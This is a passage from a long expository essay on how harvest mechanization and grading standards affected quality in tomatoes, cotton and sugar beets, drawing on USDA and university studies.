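Hanna and Lorenzen's mechanical harvester picked tomatoes for canneries. The round tomatoes sold fresh in supermarkets are a separate crop with its own varieties and buyers, and people still pick most of it by hand. People often blame the harvester for the blandness of these fresh tomatoes, but if it harmed their flavor, it did so indirectly, and several other changes were making them blander in the same decades.

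### Ripe for the cannery, green for the store

California growers of processing tomatoes wait until about 90 percent of the fruit in a field is ripe, then harvest it once. Fresh tomatoes have to survive a long trip and time on a shelf, so crews often pick them before they redden. Florida and California together grow two-thirds to three-quarters of the commercial fresh-market crop in the United States, according to *Team discovers key to restoring great tomato flavor* (2017), a University of Florida press release. Florida crews pick most of their tomatoes mature green, meaning full-sized but not yet starting to color. They usually go through a field two or three times, according to a labor study by UF/IFAS, the university's agricultural institute.

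The machine therefore picks the riper fruit, and fruit picked early tends to be less sweet. Harry Klee and Denise Tieman, plant scientists at the University of Florida, write in *Genetic challenges of flavor improvement in tomato* (2013) that picking tomatoes immature and handling them badly afterwards probably accounts for much of the public's dissatisfaction. They also list faults in the varieties themselves, but a good variety cannot fully make up for an early harvest. The geneticist Esther van der Knaap explained why in *Smithsonian* magazine's *The Quest to Return Tomatoes to Their Full-Flavored Glory* (2017). A really good tomato ripens on the vine, so it will always be soft, and it would rot if a store kept it for four weeks. A shipper who needs tomatoes to last that long therefore cannot use the best fruit, whether it is picked by hand or by machine.

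### Why Florida kept its pickers

Florida growers did consider machines to cut costs. Their share of the American winter market had fallen from about 57 percent in 1963–64 to 39 percent in 1970–71, mainly because of imports from Mexico. The industry and the state's experiment stations worked on a $30,000 processing-tomato harvester that engineers had modified for fresh fruit, and a $12,000 "semiharvester" towed by a tractor, on which workers shook the vines by hand. Zepp (1973), in *Wages, Mechanization, and Employment in Harvesting Florida Tomatoes*, estimated each method's cost per ton in the 1971–72 season at different minimum wages.

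| Minimum hourly wage | Hand picking | Modified harvester | Harvester compared with hand picking |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.30 | $28.00 | $32.57 | $4.57 more |
| $1.60 | $31.70 | $32.17 | $0.47 more |
| $1.90 | $35.39 | $31.78 | $3.61 less |
| $2.20 | $39.09 | $31.39 | $7.70 less |
| $2.50 | $42.78 | $30.99 | $11.79 less |

The minimum wage that season was $1.30, so the modified harvester would have cost over $4 a ton more than hand picking. The semiharvester, at a little over $34 a ton for every wage in the table, would have cost over $6 more. The cost of hand picking is almost all wages, so it rises with them. The machines' costs fall slightly as wages rise, because Zepp counted the fruit they lost as a cost, and a lost tomato is a smaller loss when it would have cost more to pick and pack. Interpolating between the table's rows, the modified harvester breaks even with hand picking at a minimum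 wage of about $1.63.

The Senate had passed a bill to raise the farm minimum wage to $2.20 within three years, which would have given the machine an advantage of $7.70 a ton. Zepp still expected machines to pick no more than 10 percent of the crop within four to six years. Florida had enough pickers, whereas California growers had just lost their braceros when they switched. A harvester also costs its owner money in a year when the crop fails. Florida's winter weather can also make fields planted two weeks apart mature at the same time. A grower can handle that by hiring more pickers, but a machine's capacity is fixed.

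Even that cautious forecast seems to have been too high. UF/IFAS (2024) reported that Florida farmers have always picked their tomatoes by hand. Cost explains the decision in 1971–72, but it does not explain the fifty years since very well. Jay Scott, a Florida breeder who had worked on machine harvesting in the 1970s, gave another reason in Farm Progress' *Tomato researchers look to boost productivity, lower input costs*. A little bruising doesn't matter in California, where the tomatoes go into ketchup, but fresh tomatoes have to be free of blemishes, and the machine could not reliably meet that standard.

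Scott and his successor, Sam Hutton, eventually bred hybrids for a machine to pick. The plants need no stakes, which would get in a harvester's way, and their fruit comes off without a stem. *Growers Hope Machine-Harvestable Tomatoes Can Help Lower Labor Costs*, in Central Florida Ag News, quotes Jessica Chitwood-Brown, who took over the work: "We aren't all the way there yet." In Specialty Crop Grower's *Chitwood-Brown Discusses Machine Harvesting of Tomatoes*, she described an intermediate step in which crews would pick these plants by hand, just once. Growers would save on staking and repeat harvests if the single picking yielded enough good fruit.

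### What modern varieties lack

The complaint that tomatoes have lost flavor has some chemical support. Compared with older varieties, modern commercial tomatoes have significantly less of many of the flavor chemicals people respond to. Tieman, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *A chemical genetic roadmap to improved tomato flavor*, measured flavor chemicals in 398 modern, heirloom and wild tomatoes and sequenced their genomes. They also gave about 100 of the varieties to consumer panels, in which roughly 75 people rated each tomato for sweetness, sourness and overall liking (Tieman, *Bringing the flavor back to modern tomatoes*, 2017). They then matched the ratings to the chemistry to identify which chemicals people respond to.

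Tomato flavor comes from sugars and acids, which act on the tongue, and from volatiles, chemicals that evaporate easily and supply the aroma. Tomatoes contain more than 400 volatiles, of which about 25 contribute to flavor. Klee told *Smithsonian* that 13 of those 25 are significantly lower in modern varieties. The most abundant volatiles are not always the most important. Klee and Tieman report from earlier panels that cis-3-hexenal, one of the most abundant, did not affect how much people liked a tomato, while the much scarcer geranial did. Some volatiles also make a tomato taste sweeter without adding sugar.

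Sugar and aroma seem to have declined for different reasons. Bigger tomatoes tend to have less sugar, and a plant that carries a lot of large fruit at once cannot supply them all with enough sugar. Klee and colleagues found signs of selection for large, less sugary fruit going back to Native American growers before Columbus, though the effect is dramatic in modern varieties. Breeders gained size and yield in exchange for the sugar, but gained much less from the loss of aroma. Klee sees no obvious link between the aroma volatiles and firmness or shelf life, and describes their decline as close to what chance would produce. A parent plant picked for some other trait might carry a weaker version of an aroma gene, and breeders weren't checking for that.

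In the model of the breeder with twelve units of effort, the breeder gave up flavor for yield and toughness. A quality that breeders don't select for can also decline through neglect, without any gain in other qualities.

Checking flavor would have been hard. Taste panels and chemical tests are too slow and expensive for a breeder with thousands of seedlings, and the same variety can taste very different from one harvest to the next. Klee and Tieman followed one variety whose liking score was about 25 in March 2010 and about 10 in May 2012. That difference is nearly half the full range of scores, which ran from 2 to 33 across roughly 100 varieties and all seasons. A breeder relying on a single tasting could easily have discarded the better plant.

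### The gene behind the even color

The best-known genetic explanation for bland tomatoes concerns color. Unripe tomatoes of the older type have dark green shoulders around the stem, which redden last. Breeders came to prefer unripe fruit that is pale green all over, because it ripens more evenly and makes it easier to judge when to harvest. *Uniform ripening encodes a Golden 2-like transcription factor* (Powell et al., 2012) explains how that preference affected the fruit.

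They traced the trait to a gene called SlGLK2. Its protein turns on other genes that build chloroplasts, the parts of a cell that use light to make sugar. In every pale variety they examined, the gene had one extra letter of DNA, which shifts how the cell reads everything after it. The cell stops building the protein after 80 amino acids instead of 310, and the fragment does not work. Leaves are unaffected because a related gene does the same job there, but that gene is barely active in fruit, so pale fruit develops poorer chloroplasts. A growing tomato makes as much as a fifth of its sugar itself and gets the rest from the leaves, so poorer chloroplasts leave it less sweet when ripe.

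The effect is easy to exaggerate. Fruit with the working gene had 10 percent more soluble solids, which are mostly sugars, than fruit with the broken one. In a separate experiment, Powell and colleagues gave pale tomatoes a similar gene from *Arabidopsis*, a small plant common in laboratories, that was active throughout the fruit rather than mainly in the shoulders. Glucose and fructose rose 40 percent and soluble solids 21 percent. *Why supermarket tomatoes look great but taste bland* (Yong, 2012), a popular account of the work, repeated the 40 percent figure. That figure measures what genetic engineering could add to a modern tomato, which is much more than breeders took away.

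A tomato with 5 percent soluble solids would gain half a percentage point from the natural version of the gene. The fresh lots that Bates and Strobel tested in 1969 varied by more than that, from under 4 percent to almost 6. The broken gene matters, but differences between varieties, places and seasons can easily outweigh it.

The engineered fruit was also evenly colored, but dark green instead of pale, and the plants yielded as much as before. So even color does not have to mean less sugar. Breeders happened to get even color by making the shoulders as pale as the rest of the fruit, and they could not have known what this did inside it.

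The dates suggest that the harvester didn't cause this loss. Powell and colleagues cite a 1935 description of the gene and put the start of widespread selection about 70 years before their paper, or around 1940. Hanna had barely begun his project by then, and machines picked hardly any tomatoes until the mid-1960s.

The harvester may still have helped make the trait universal in processing tomatoes. Bates and Strobel wrote that any future processing variety would have the uniform green color, because such fruit does not get sunburned or stay yellow at the top. Canners would have wanted this from hand-picked fruit too, but a harvester that passes through a field only once gives growers another reason to want every tomato to ripen evenly.

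Canners had some protection against the side effect. Bates and Strobel wanted more than 5 percent soluble solids in tomatoes for juice, puree and ketchup, and they measured it, so breeders had a reason to recover the lost sugar another way. Growers of fresh tomatoes had no such reason, because buyers mostly paid them by the pound, with no premium for taste.

### Dividing the blame

Nobody has worked out what percentage of the lost flavor each cause explains, and the causes overlap. For the supermarket tomato, early picking and long shipping probably matter most, and they also influenced breeding. Many commercial varieties carry one copy of a mutation called *rin*, which slows ripening and extends shelf life. Klee and Tieman report that these plants make less of some flavor volatiles.

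Yield is nearly as important. Klee and Tieman cite figures showing that American yields of fresh tomatoes had risen 300 percent since 1970, and fruit contains less sugar when a plant carries that much of it. Breeders also spread the pale-shoulder gene to improve the fruit's appearance, but it lowers soluble solids by roughly a tenth. Some aroma was also lost by chance.

The machine's direct share of the flavor loss is close to zero, because it did not pick the fruit. It has two indirect links to the loss, the first through firmness. The University of Florida and the H.J. Heinz Company together bred firmer tomatoes, which UF/IFAS describes as the main source of firmness for breeding programs around the world. The same project led to Florida MH-1, a variety that machines could harvest, so some of the firmness of modern fresh tomatoes may come from work that also served the machine. But shippers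 wanted firm fruit anyway, and if Klee is right that firmness and aroma have no obvious connection, the added firmness need not have reduced aroma much.

The other link is the compact plant that sets its fruit all at once. Hanna needed such plants because his machine could pick a field only once. Fresh-market growers wanted them for hand picking, since a crew that finds more ripe or mature fruit on each pass costs less per ton. These plants carry a heavier load of fruit, and the fruit is less sweet. Growers wanted to save labor whether they picked by machine or by hand, so the fresh-tomato industry would probably have bred these plants even without the harvester.

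The harvester caused more of the flavor loss in canned tomatoes than in fresh ones. When Hanna bred VF-145, he put surviving the harvester ahead of flavor. No known tasting panel has compared VF-145 with the varieties it replaced, so the size of the loss is unknown. Cooking, salt and seasoning also hide some of the difference that people would taste in a salad.

### A tomato too ugly to ship

In one case, a rule about appearance kept fruit that people liked off the market, with no machine involved. Florida's fresh tomatoes are subject to a federal marketing order, a set of rules that local growers on the Florida Tomato Committee help to run. Before the 1998–99 season, the committee had the minimum grade raised from U.S. No. 3 to U.S. No. 2 for tomatoes leaving the regulated area. A No. 2 tomato cannot be decidedly kidney-shaped, lopsided, elongated or ridged.

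Joe Procacci, whose family company was one of the country's largest tomato growers, had spent 20 years and $3 million developing a tomato that would taste like one grown in a backyard. It was often lopsided, with deep ridges around the stem, and he called it the UglyRipe. According to *Ugly tomatoes are sitting pretty* (Hoag, 2007), the committee exempted the UglyRipe from the shape rules for three seasons after its commercial launch in 1999, then withdrew the exemption in 2003. Committee members feared that ugly fruit would put shoppers off Florida tomatoes in general. Procacci suspected they were jealous of his sales.

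He could still sell any UglyRipe inside Florida and ship the better-shaped ones elsewhere. In November 2004 his company asked again for an exemption, which needed eight votes. In January 2005 the committee voted eight to three against it (The Produce News, 2005, *"UglyRipe" tomato petition denied*). His spokesman said the company would lose eight of every ten tomatoes if it had to meet the grade. That figure includes the six it already left in the field because they failed its own standards, so the grade itself would have removed about half of the fruit the company was willing to sell.

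The committee reasonably argued that exempting one brand would be unfair to other growers, who also threw away misshapen fruit but would still be barred from selling it. Governor Jeb Bush made the same objection. Another concern was that growers might pass off rejected tomatoes of ordinary varieties as a special kind.

The Department of Agriculture overruled the committee in January 2007. Its rule in the *Federal Register* (2007) exempted the UglyRipe only from the shape requirements. The tomato still had to meet the No. 2 standards for maturity, softness, decay and damage, and auditors would track it from seed to store so that no other variety could use the exemption. Of 88 public comments, 79 favored the exemption, and many of those praised the taste. These comments are weaker evidence of flavor than a blind tasting, but shoppers were also paying a premium price for the fruit, about $3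 a pound.

A second brand, Vintage Ripes, later got the same treatment. The department refused a request to exempt all heirloom tomatoes because a broad exemption could let in low-grade tomatoes of standard varieties, according to *Partial Exemption to Minimum Grade Requirements for Fresh Tomatoes* (2009). Other growers could apply for exemptions one brand at a time.

The exemption removed an obstacle but did not add a measure of flavor to the grade. It left shoppers to judge the taste, which worked because they could recognize the brand and buy it again.

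### Breeding flavor back

With Tieman and colleagues' genome data, breeders can test for flavor more cheaply than with a tasting panel. A breeder can cross a modern variety with a good heirloom, then repeatedly cross the offspring back to the modern parent. In each round, the breeder reads the seedlings' DNA, throws out those without the markers for good flavor and grows the rest. Only the few plants that reach maturity then need tasting and chemical analysis. Breeders already select seedlings for disease resistance this way.

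Aroma should be easier to restore than sugar. People can smell these volatiles at very low concentrations, so Klee thought that doubling many of them would take little from the plant. Sugar is harder because raising it tends to reduce size and yield. He estimated that heirloom-quality flavor would cut the crop by perhaps 10 percent, which he doubted growers of ordinary commercial tomatoes would accept. He expected the result to fall short of a fresh Brandywine, a well-known heirloom, but to be "a lot better" than what stores were selling.

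In January 2017, Klee thought the traits might take three to four years to reach new varieties. His laboratory was already sending seeds of two flavorful tomatoes, Garden Gem and Garden Treasure, to home gardeners who donated to the research. Gardeners are the easiest customers for such a tomato because they eat what they grow rather than ship it. UF/IFAS's *Today and Tomorrow* presents these varieties alongside the compact, firm plants the same program is developing for a single machine harvest.

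Some commercial tomatoes have become sweeter without this method. *Breeding Has Increased the Diversity of Cultivated Tomato in The Netherlands* reports that the ratio of sugar to acid in Dutch varieties rose significantly over three decades, partly because of sugary cherry tomatoes and partly because medium-sized and large fruit became less acidic. Lower acidity makes a tomato seem sweeter without giving it more sugar, and the ratio does not measure aroma. Still, the Dutch figures are evidence that commercial breeding does not have to make tomatoes less sweet.

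The remaining difficulty is getting someone to pay for flavor. *What it takes to make a new — branded — tomato* (Malone and Pashman, September 2026) follows an effort to create a new tomato brand, as names like Honeycrisp apples and Cuties oranges were becoming more common in the produce aisle. A name lets shoppers ask for a variety they liked again, which they can't do if the tomato is unlabeled. A grower might then earn enough per pound to make up for a smaller crop.

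## Cotton picking machines, ginning and the grading of cotton

Spinning mills want cotton fiber that makes strong, even yarn and seldom breaks during spinning. For much of the twentieth century, they bought cotton based on grades from classers, experts who judged its color, leaf content and fiber length by eye and hand. Mechanical harvesting left more leaf in the cotton. Gins, the plants that separate fiber from seed, installed machines to remove it, which could raise a bale's grade while damaging its fiber.

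### Spindles and strippers

Ripe cotton sits in an open boll, a dry pod in which the fibers cling to the seeds. A hand picker pulls out the fiber and seeds, together called seed cotton, and leaves the rest on the plant.

Wanjura, Baker and Barnes (2017), in *Harvesting*, describe the two machines that replaced hand pickers in the United States. One, the spindle picker, has rows of tapered, barbed spindles that turn about 4,200 times a minute. The barbs hook the fibers and wind them around the spindle, and a fast-turning pad wipes the cotton off. The drums that carry the spindles turn at the machine's forward speed, so the spindles don't rake through the plant. But metal plates press the whole plant against the spindles, and some leaf and stem comes away with the cotton.

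A cotton stripper passes the plant between two rolls fitted with brushes and rubber bats, which break off the bolls along with leaves and some branches. Strippers gather 97 to 99 percent of the cotton, compared with 85 to 90 percent for spindle pickers, and cost about a third as much. They suit the dry, windy plains of Texas and Oklahoma, where yields are low and growers plant varieties whose bolls hold the cotton tightly in storms. Strippers harvested about 35 percent of the American crop in 2015. Most now carry a field cleaner, which removes burs (the empty pods) and sticks before the cotton reaches the basket.

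Chapman and Stedronsky (1959), in *Ginning Acala Cottons in the Southwest*, measured trash in the same varieties picked by hand and by spindle. In Acala 4-42, a California variety, hand-picked cotton was 2.8 percent trash in midseason and 5.8 percent late in the season, while machine-picked cotton was 4.8 and 10.8 percent. Porter, Wanjura and colleagues (2017), in *Tracking Cotton Fiber Quality and Foreign Matter through a Stripper Harvester*, sampled cotton at several points inside a stripper in Texas and had workers pick the same fields by hand.

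| Harvest method | Chapman and Stedronsky | Porter and colleagues | Wanjura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 1.3–5.8% | 1.6% | – |
| Spindle picker | 4.8–10.8% | – | 11.1% |
| Stripper with field cleaner | – | 7.7% | 23.2% |
| Stripper without field cleaner | – | 17.7% | 35.8% |

The columns differ in fields, varieties and sampling methods, so comparisons within a column are more reliable than comparisons between columns. In the last column, the spindle picker brings in 154 pounds of trash for every 480-pound bale of clean fiber, and the stripper without a field cleaner brings in 667 pounds.

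### Fewer leaves and shorter plants

The cheapest way to keep leaf out of cotton is to remove it from the plant before harvest. Growers spray defoliants, which make the plant form a separation layer at the base of each leaf stem so that the leaf drops. Many also use ethephon, the chemical that ripens processing tomatoes, to open the bolls sooner. Ethephon does not mature the fiber inside, so spraying too early can reduce the yield. Cotton that will be harvested by stripper also needs a killing frost or a drying chemical to make the stems brittle enough to snap.

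The plants changed too. Wanjura and colleagues recommend keeping them below about 48 inches for a spindle picker and 36 inches for a stripper, using growth regulators if necessary. Varieties that carry their bolls higher off the ground are easier for either machine to harvest.

These changes did little harm to the fiber and eventually worked well. By 1958, according to USDA's *Effects of Lint Cleaning of Cotton*, carefully handled machine-picked cotton could match the grade of hand-picked cotton because of better pickers, skilled operators, new varieties and defoliants. But by then many gins had already bought equipment to deal with the trash.

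### The lint cleaner

Machine-picked cotton often reached the gin damp and mixed with leaves. Ginners dried it with hot air, ran it through cleaners that shook out the larger pieces of trash, and then separated the fiber, called lint, from the seeds. Smaller pieces remained in the lint. In a saw-type lint cleaner, rollers feed a layer of lint onto a cylinder of saw teeth, which carries it past bars that knock out the trash. The teeth also break some fibers and tangle others into small knots called neps.

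Only 28 American gins had lint cleaners in the 1948–49 season. Six years later about 2,275 had them, roughly a third of all gins, and those gins ran about 94 percent of their cotton through the cleaners. Running every bale the same way was simpler at the height of the season, and growers often asked for it.

The grade gave gins a reason to use lint cleaners. It depended mainly on color and leaf, while fiber length, known as staple, was judged separately. Light color and little leaf had usually gone together, but a lint cleaner could remove the leaf without changing the color much. It could also damage the fiber while removing leaf, which made the grade a less reliable guide to how the cotton would spin. This is closer to Goodhart's law than to specification drift, because gins pursued a standard that nobody had rewritten for the machine.

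Growers did not always profit from the better grade. For the 1958 USDA study, government classers graded samples taken from 889 bales at eight California gins before and after lint cleaning. The most effective type of cleaner added about 0.8 cents a pound to the price, worth $4 a bale, but removed 16.5 pounds, which canceled the gain. Across four types of cleaner, the average bale lost $0.38 to $1.40 in value, before a service charge of about $1.60. Cleaning was profitable for some of the trashiest cotton but usually lost money on the best. Growers who asked for it on every bale were treating the price per pound as a proxy for their income.

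### One bale through the gin

USDA's *Fiber and Spinning Properties of Cotton* (1964) traced the effects as far as the yarn. Researchers ginned 93 bales of a single variety from the Mississippi Delta, 87 of them machine-picked. The main experiment combined three levels of drying, three levels of seed-cotton cleaning, and zero, one or two lint cleaners. They ran each of the 27 combinations three times. Classers graded the lint, a laboratory measured its fibers, and a pilot mill spun it.

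The next table follows a bale that starts at 500 pounds. The weights are estimates, after deducting the 8 pounds of usable lint that USDA estimated two cleaners would remove along with the trash.

| | Moderate drying, no lint cleaner | Moderate drying, two lint cleaners | Heavy drying, two lint cleaners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bale weight, pounds | 500.0 | 465.7 | 446.8 |
| Price per pound, 1959 | 24.29¢ | 29.96¢ | 31.55¢ |
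| Bale value, 1959 | $121.45 | $139.52 | $140.97 |
| Bale value at 1961 prices | $151.30 | $155.26 | $152.76 |
| Average fiber length, inches | 1.07 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Fibers under half an inch | 7.2% | 7.9% | 10.8% |
| Yarn strength index | 2,069 | 2,012 | 1,812 |
| Breaks in fine yarn per 1,000 spindle hours | 76 | 72 | 325 |

With moderate drying, two lint cleaners reduced the grower's cotton by 34.3 pounds, worth $8.33 at the original price. The better grade added 5.67 cents to each remaining pound, or about $26.40 in total, for a net gain of $18.07. The yarn was about 3 percent weaker, a small loss for much cleaner cotton.

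Heavy drying is harder to defend, because it made the yarn a further 10 percent weaker and raised the number of breaks from 72 to 325 while earning the grower another $1.45. By 1961 the market paid smaller premiums for good grades, so the same extra drying would have lost the grower $2.50. The incentive to dry heavily and damage the fiber therefore depended on how much more buyers paid for a cleaner-looking bale.

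In 1959, after allowing for waste, heavily dried and cleaned cotton cost mills 34.99 cents per pound of usable fiber, 24 percent more than the 28.20 cents for the uncleaned cotton in the first column, and it made the weakest yarn. The damage from drying and cleaning mattered less for coarser yarn, which broke about equally often with either cotton, apparently because the cleaned cotton had less trash, which made up for its shorter fibers. A mill making coarse cloth could therefore reasonably accept cotton that would stop the machines in a mill spinning fine yarn.

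Classers tended to judge the fiber longer after lint cleaning, although it had become shorter. The staple length they assigned, averaged over all levels of drying, rose from 33.1 thirty-seconds of an inch without lint cleaning to 33.6 after two cleaners. The laboratory sorted the fibers by length and found that the average had fallen from 1.05 to 1.03 inches.

Most of the harm seems to have come from removing the trash rather than from picking by machine. Six hand-picked bales went through the same gin. With the simplest cleaning, machine-picked cotton made yarn as strong as the hand-picked cotton did, though classers graded the hand-picked cotton two grades higher. Six bales is a small sample.

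The 1958 study found no consistent damage to the fiber, but its methods may help explain why its result differs from that of the 1964 experiment. Its researchers used the Fibrograph, an optical instrument that showed smaller differences than hand sorting in the 1964 experiment, and they did not test heavy drying combined with two cleaners.

### Mills complain

In the 1950s, mill managers complained to USDA that excessive machining at gins broke fibers and made their lengths less uniform. They also said it ground the remaining trash into particles too small for a classer to notice and too deeply embedded for a mill to remove. Looney, LaPlue and colleagues (1963) addressed manufacturers' doubts about both the fiber and the yarn in *Multiple Lint Cleaning at Cotton Gins*. Later microscope work in *Effect of Machine-Fiber Interaction on Cotton Fiber Quality* supported part of the complaint, showing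 that the trash particles became smaller as the cotton passed through picking, ginning and cleaning.

California took about 30 years to go from 1 to 95 percent machine-harvested cotton, according to Vandermeer, compared with six years for processing tomatoes. Nationally, machine pickers harvested only about 16 percent of the cotton crop in 1954–55, so mills could compare cleaned with uncleaned cotton while plenty of both was still on the market. The slow pace probably helped mills notice the problem, but it also mattered that they count broken threads every day, whereas nobody was routinely measuring the flavor of ketchup.

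Prices did not reflect the damage even after people had noticed it. USDA pointed out in 1958 that buyers had no quick, cheap way to detect uneven fiber length before they bought a bale. *Upland Fiber Changes Due to Ginning and Lint Cleaning* (Hughs, Armijo and Foulk, 2013) quotes the National Cotton Council's 1963 advice that gins should use no more lint cleaning than they needed for "maximum bale value." That advice discouraged waste, but it protected the fiber only to the extent that the market paid for undamaged fiber.

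### From the classer's eye to the instrument

The older system's one great advantage was that buyers everywhere could use it. The Universal Cotton Standards Agreement of 1923 made American standards the international ones. USDA's *Cotton Fiber Testing and Standardization* describes the physical samples that classing offices around the world still use for comparison.

Instruments took over cotton grading one quality at a time. The High Volume Instrument (HVI) measures length, strength, color, trash and micronaire, an airflow reading that reflects how fine and mature the fibers are. Wilbanks (1992) reports in *Cotton Division HVI Operations for the 1991 Crop* that USDA used HVI on 53.5 percent of the bales it classed from the 1990 crop and 98.8 percent of those from the 1991 crop.

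Instruments had reported color since 1991, but human classers kept making the official judgment until 2000. According to a notice in the Federal Register, the industry wanted people to keep deciding color because it had long been so important to cotton's quality. Once the industry trusted the readings, it asked for the change. USDA's *Revision of Cotton Classification Procedures for Determining Cotton Leaf Grade* (2012) then gave leaf grade to the instrument as well. By 2018, according to a USDA guide (2018), the classer's remaining job was to identify extraneous matter, such as bark that strippers can tear from the stalk. In 2015, bark cost growers in Texas and neighboring states $14 or $24 a bale, depending on the severity.

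This moved the specification closer to what mills need. Strength, length and fineness all affect spinning, and a grower can now earn more for them even if the cotton looks ordinary. Buyers can also match a bale to its use. Short, coarse fibers are good enough for blue jeans, while a light summer dress needs long, fine ones, according to an article in USDA's research magazine.

The instruments are less good at detecting damage from the gin. In the 1964 experiment, neither drying nor cleaning changed fiber strength or micronaire, so those two readings would have been the same for the cotton that made the best yarn and the cotton that made the worst. Length measurements do show some of the damage. Hughs and colleagues divided cotton of one variety into 25 lots and put some through a saw gin followed by zero, one, two or three lint cleaners. The calculated staple fell from 36 thirty-seconds of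 an inch with no cleaner to 34 with three. Fibers under half an inch rose from 17.4 to 21.7 percent, and yarn breaks rose from 6.2 to 51 per 1,000 spindle hours. Yet even the cotton from three cleaners would have received no discount for uniformity, strength or micronaire. One or two cleaners did much less harm, and the increase in yarn breaks was too small to be statistically reliable.

USDA's 2018 guide does not include short fiber or neps in its list of official measurements, although mills care about both. A lack of instruments does not fully explain the omission. For *Beltwide Cotton Quality Before and After Lint Cleaning*, Whitelock, Armijo and colleagues (2011) sampled cotton at 12 commercial gins and got a short-fiber reading from the HVI itself and a nep count from another machine. At gins with one lint cleaner, the share of samples with a good color grade rose from 46.5 to 71.4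 percent after cleaning, but neps also rose from 196 to 232 per gram, and short fiber, by the HVI's measure, from 8.4 to 9.3 percent. At gins with two, the second cleaner added another 65 neps per gram without a statistically significant further reduction in trash by weight.

### Gentler cleaning

Complaints from mills have led some gins to use fewer lint cleaners. Two saw-type lint cleaners used to be standard, but the gins that Whitelock and colleagues sampled in the Southeast and Mid-South in 2005–07 typically used one. Gins farther west used one or two.

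Engineers have also tried to make the cleaning itself less damaging. *Cleaning Lint Like Seedcotton* (Mangialardi and Anthony, 2000) looked at the machines used before ginning, a reasonable choice because that whole sequence creates only about as many neps as a single saw-type lint cleaner. Another design joined two lint cleaners in one machine and left out the parts that condense the lint and feed it to the saws. In tests it preserved fiber length better, and it led to a commercial model, the Sentinel. Air-only cleaners are gentler still. *The Effect of Various Processing Stages During Ginning on Fiber Quality* found that they had no significant effect on the fiber but removed very little trash.

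Roller gins avoid some of the breakage earlier, when they remove the seed. In the trial by Hughs and colleagues, roller-ginned cotton had 13.4 percent short fiber, less than saw-ginned cotton that had not been lint-cleaned. Roller gins used to be too slow for ordinary American cotton, but newer ones are fast enough, and those in California's San Joaquin Valley processed 112,094 bales of it in 2010.

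A gin can also leave more trash for the mill to remove. *Effect of Cleaning Treatment and Cotton Cultivar on Cotton Fiber* found that less cleaning at the gin gave yarn with fewer defects but left more waste, which mills can remove during carding, the combing step before spinning. The grower would then sell a dirtier bale at a lower grade, so someone would have to compensate the grower for the better fiber.

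Hardin and Valco (2018) still tell ginners to use the least drying and lint cleaning that will maximize bale value. For some cotton, following that advice gives the mill worse cloth. Hughs and colleagues describe experiments from the 1990s on varieties with smooth and hairy leaves, which differ in how strongly their trash clings to the lint. Smooth-leaf cotton was worth the most and made the best dyed cloth after one lint cleaner. Hairy-leaf cotton also made its best cloth after one cleaner, but it sold for the most after three.

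## Sugar beets and wine grapes, where buyers test the product

Cotton could get a better grade after a gin had damaged it, because the grade depended largely on how the cotton looked. Sugar factories are harder to mislead because they can measure the sugar in a load of beets before paying for it. Wineries have no comparable instrument for measuring quality, but they taste their wine, and researchers have often compared wine from hand-picked and machine-picked grapes.

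### One seedling from each seed

The older kind of beet "seed" is a cluster of fused fruits that produces several seedlings in a clump. Beets need room to swell, so every spring workers hoed gaps in the rows and then pulled all but one seedling from each clump. Machines could cut the gaps but couldn't thin a clump to a single seedling.

Breeders solved the problem by changing the seed. A single-germ beet bears its flowers one at a time, so each seed produces one seedling. The U.S. Department of Agriculture had tried and failed to breed such beets as early as 1903. In 1941 M. G. Bordonos reported a single-germ trait that was recessive, meaning a plant shows it only if both parents pass it on. V. F. Savitsky later discovered a more stable form, which American breeders used in a line called SL 101.

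SL 101 had monogerm seed but was a weak beet. *Development of Monogerm Varieties of Sugar Beets by the Backcross Method* (Brewbaker, Oldemeyer and Bush, 1960) describes how the Great Western Sugar Company moved the trait into a commercial variety. The company crossed SL 101 with an ordinary beet, then repeatedly crossed descendants carrying the trait back to the commercial type. Each backcross halves SL 101's average share of the genes, from a quarter after the first to under 2 percent after the fifth. In field tests in 1958 and 1959, the new beets gave 88 percent as much recoverable sugar as the commercial parent after two backcrosses, 93 percent after three, 99 percent after four and 102 percent after five. The last two figures are too close to 100 to count as real differences.

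British trials from 1960 to 1962 were less encouraging. *Trials with monogerm seed for the mechanization of spring work* (Hanbury and Mughan, 1966) found that thinning single-germ beets by machine took about 5 percent of the labor of thinning an ordinary crop by hand, provided a herbicide controlled the weeds. Thinning the same beets by hand took 90 percent, so the new seed saved little labor without the machine. The single-germ varieties also yielded at least six tons an acre less than an ordinary commercial variety.

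The two results probably differ because the varieties differed. Great Western compared its new beets with the variety it was converting, after several rounds of breeding had removed most of SL 101's faults. Hanbury and Mughan compared the single-germ varieties they had with an established competitor. Curtis, in *The monogerm character in sugar beet*, also started with relatively poor single-germ lines, and improved on them partly by crossing them with ordinary beets. A grower who judged single-germ beets by the early varieties would have seen a real loss, though breeders could correct it.

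### Paying for sugar

Growers have raised beets solely for sugar only since the late 1700s, when it became possible to measure the sugar in the juice, according to Panella, Kaffka and colleagues (2014), in *Sugarbeet*. They give the yield that matters to a factory as, in effect,

recoverable sugar = root weight × (share of sugar − share lost to molasses).

Molasses is the syrup left over after a factory has extracted all the sugar it can. Sodium, potassium and some nitrogen compounds in the root keep sugar in the syrup, and poorly managed nitrogen fertilizer adds to the loss. A factory that paid by weight alone would encourage growers to produce large, watery roots. If it paid for total sugar, it would still pay for some it could not extract.

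The Red River Valley cooperative American Crystal Sugar (2024) tests varieties on this basis. In trials at 12 sites, it estimates revenue from a payment of $54.53 for a ton of beets with 17.5 percent sugar and a 1.5 percent loss to molasses. Such a ton holds 320 pounds of recoverable sugar, so a field yielding 30 tons an acre gives 9,600 pounds. A variety that yielded 33 tons an acre at 16 percent sugar, with the same loss, would give 290 pounds a ton and 9,570 pounds an acre. The farmer would haul 10 percent more beets to deliver slightly less sugar.

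A breeder also has to get the variety approved. American Crystal Sugar compares candidates with a set of benchmark varieties, and some that miss full approval can still qualify because they resist particular root diseases, a quality that a sugar reading from a healthy field would not show.

Panella and colleagues report that American sugar beets went from about 10 tons an acre and 10 percent sugar to more than 29 tons and 18 percent in a century. Before processing losses, that is an increase from about 1 ton of sugar an acre to more than 5. Over the last 50 years of that period, root yield improved more than sugar content, but both rose, whereas breeders of fresh tomatoes increased size and yield while sugar fell. Paying for sugar is a likely reason for the difference. Better farming and disease resistance also raised beet yields, though, and Panella and colleagues say breeding's contribution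 is difficult to isolate. Beet buyers were also unusually involved in breeding, as Great Western developed its own seed and sugar processors often owned the seed companies.

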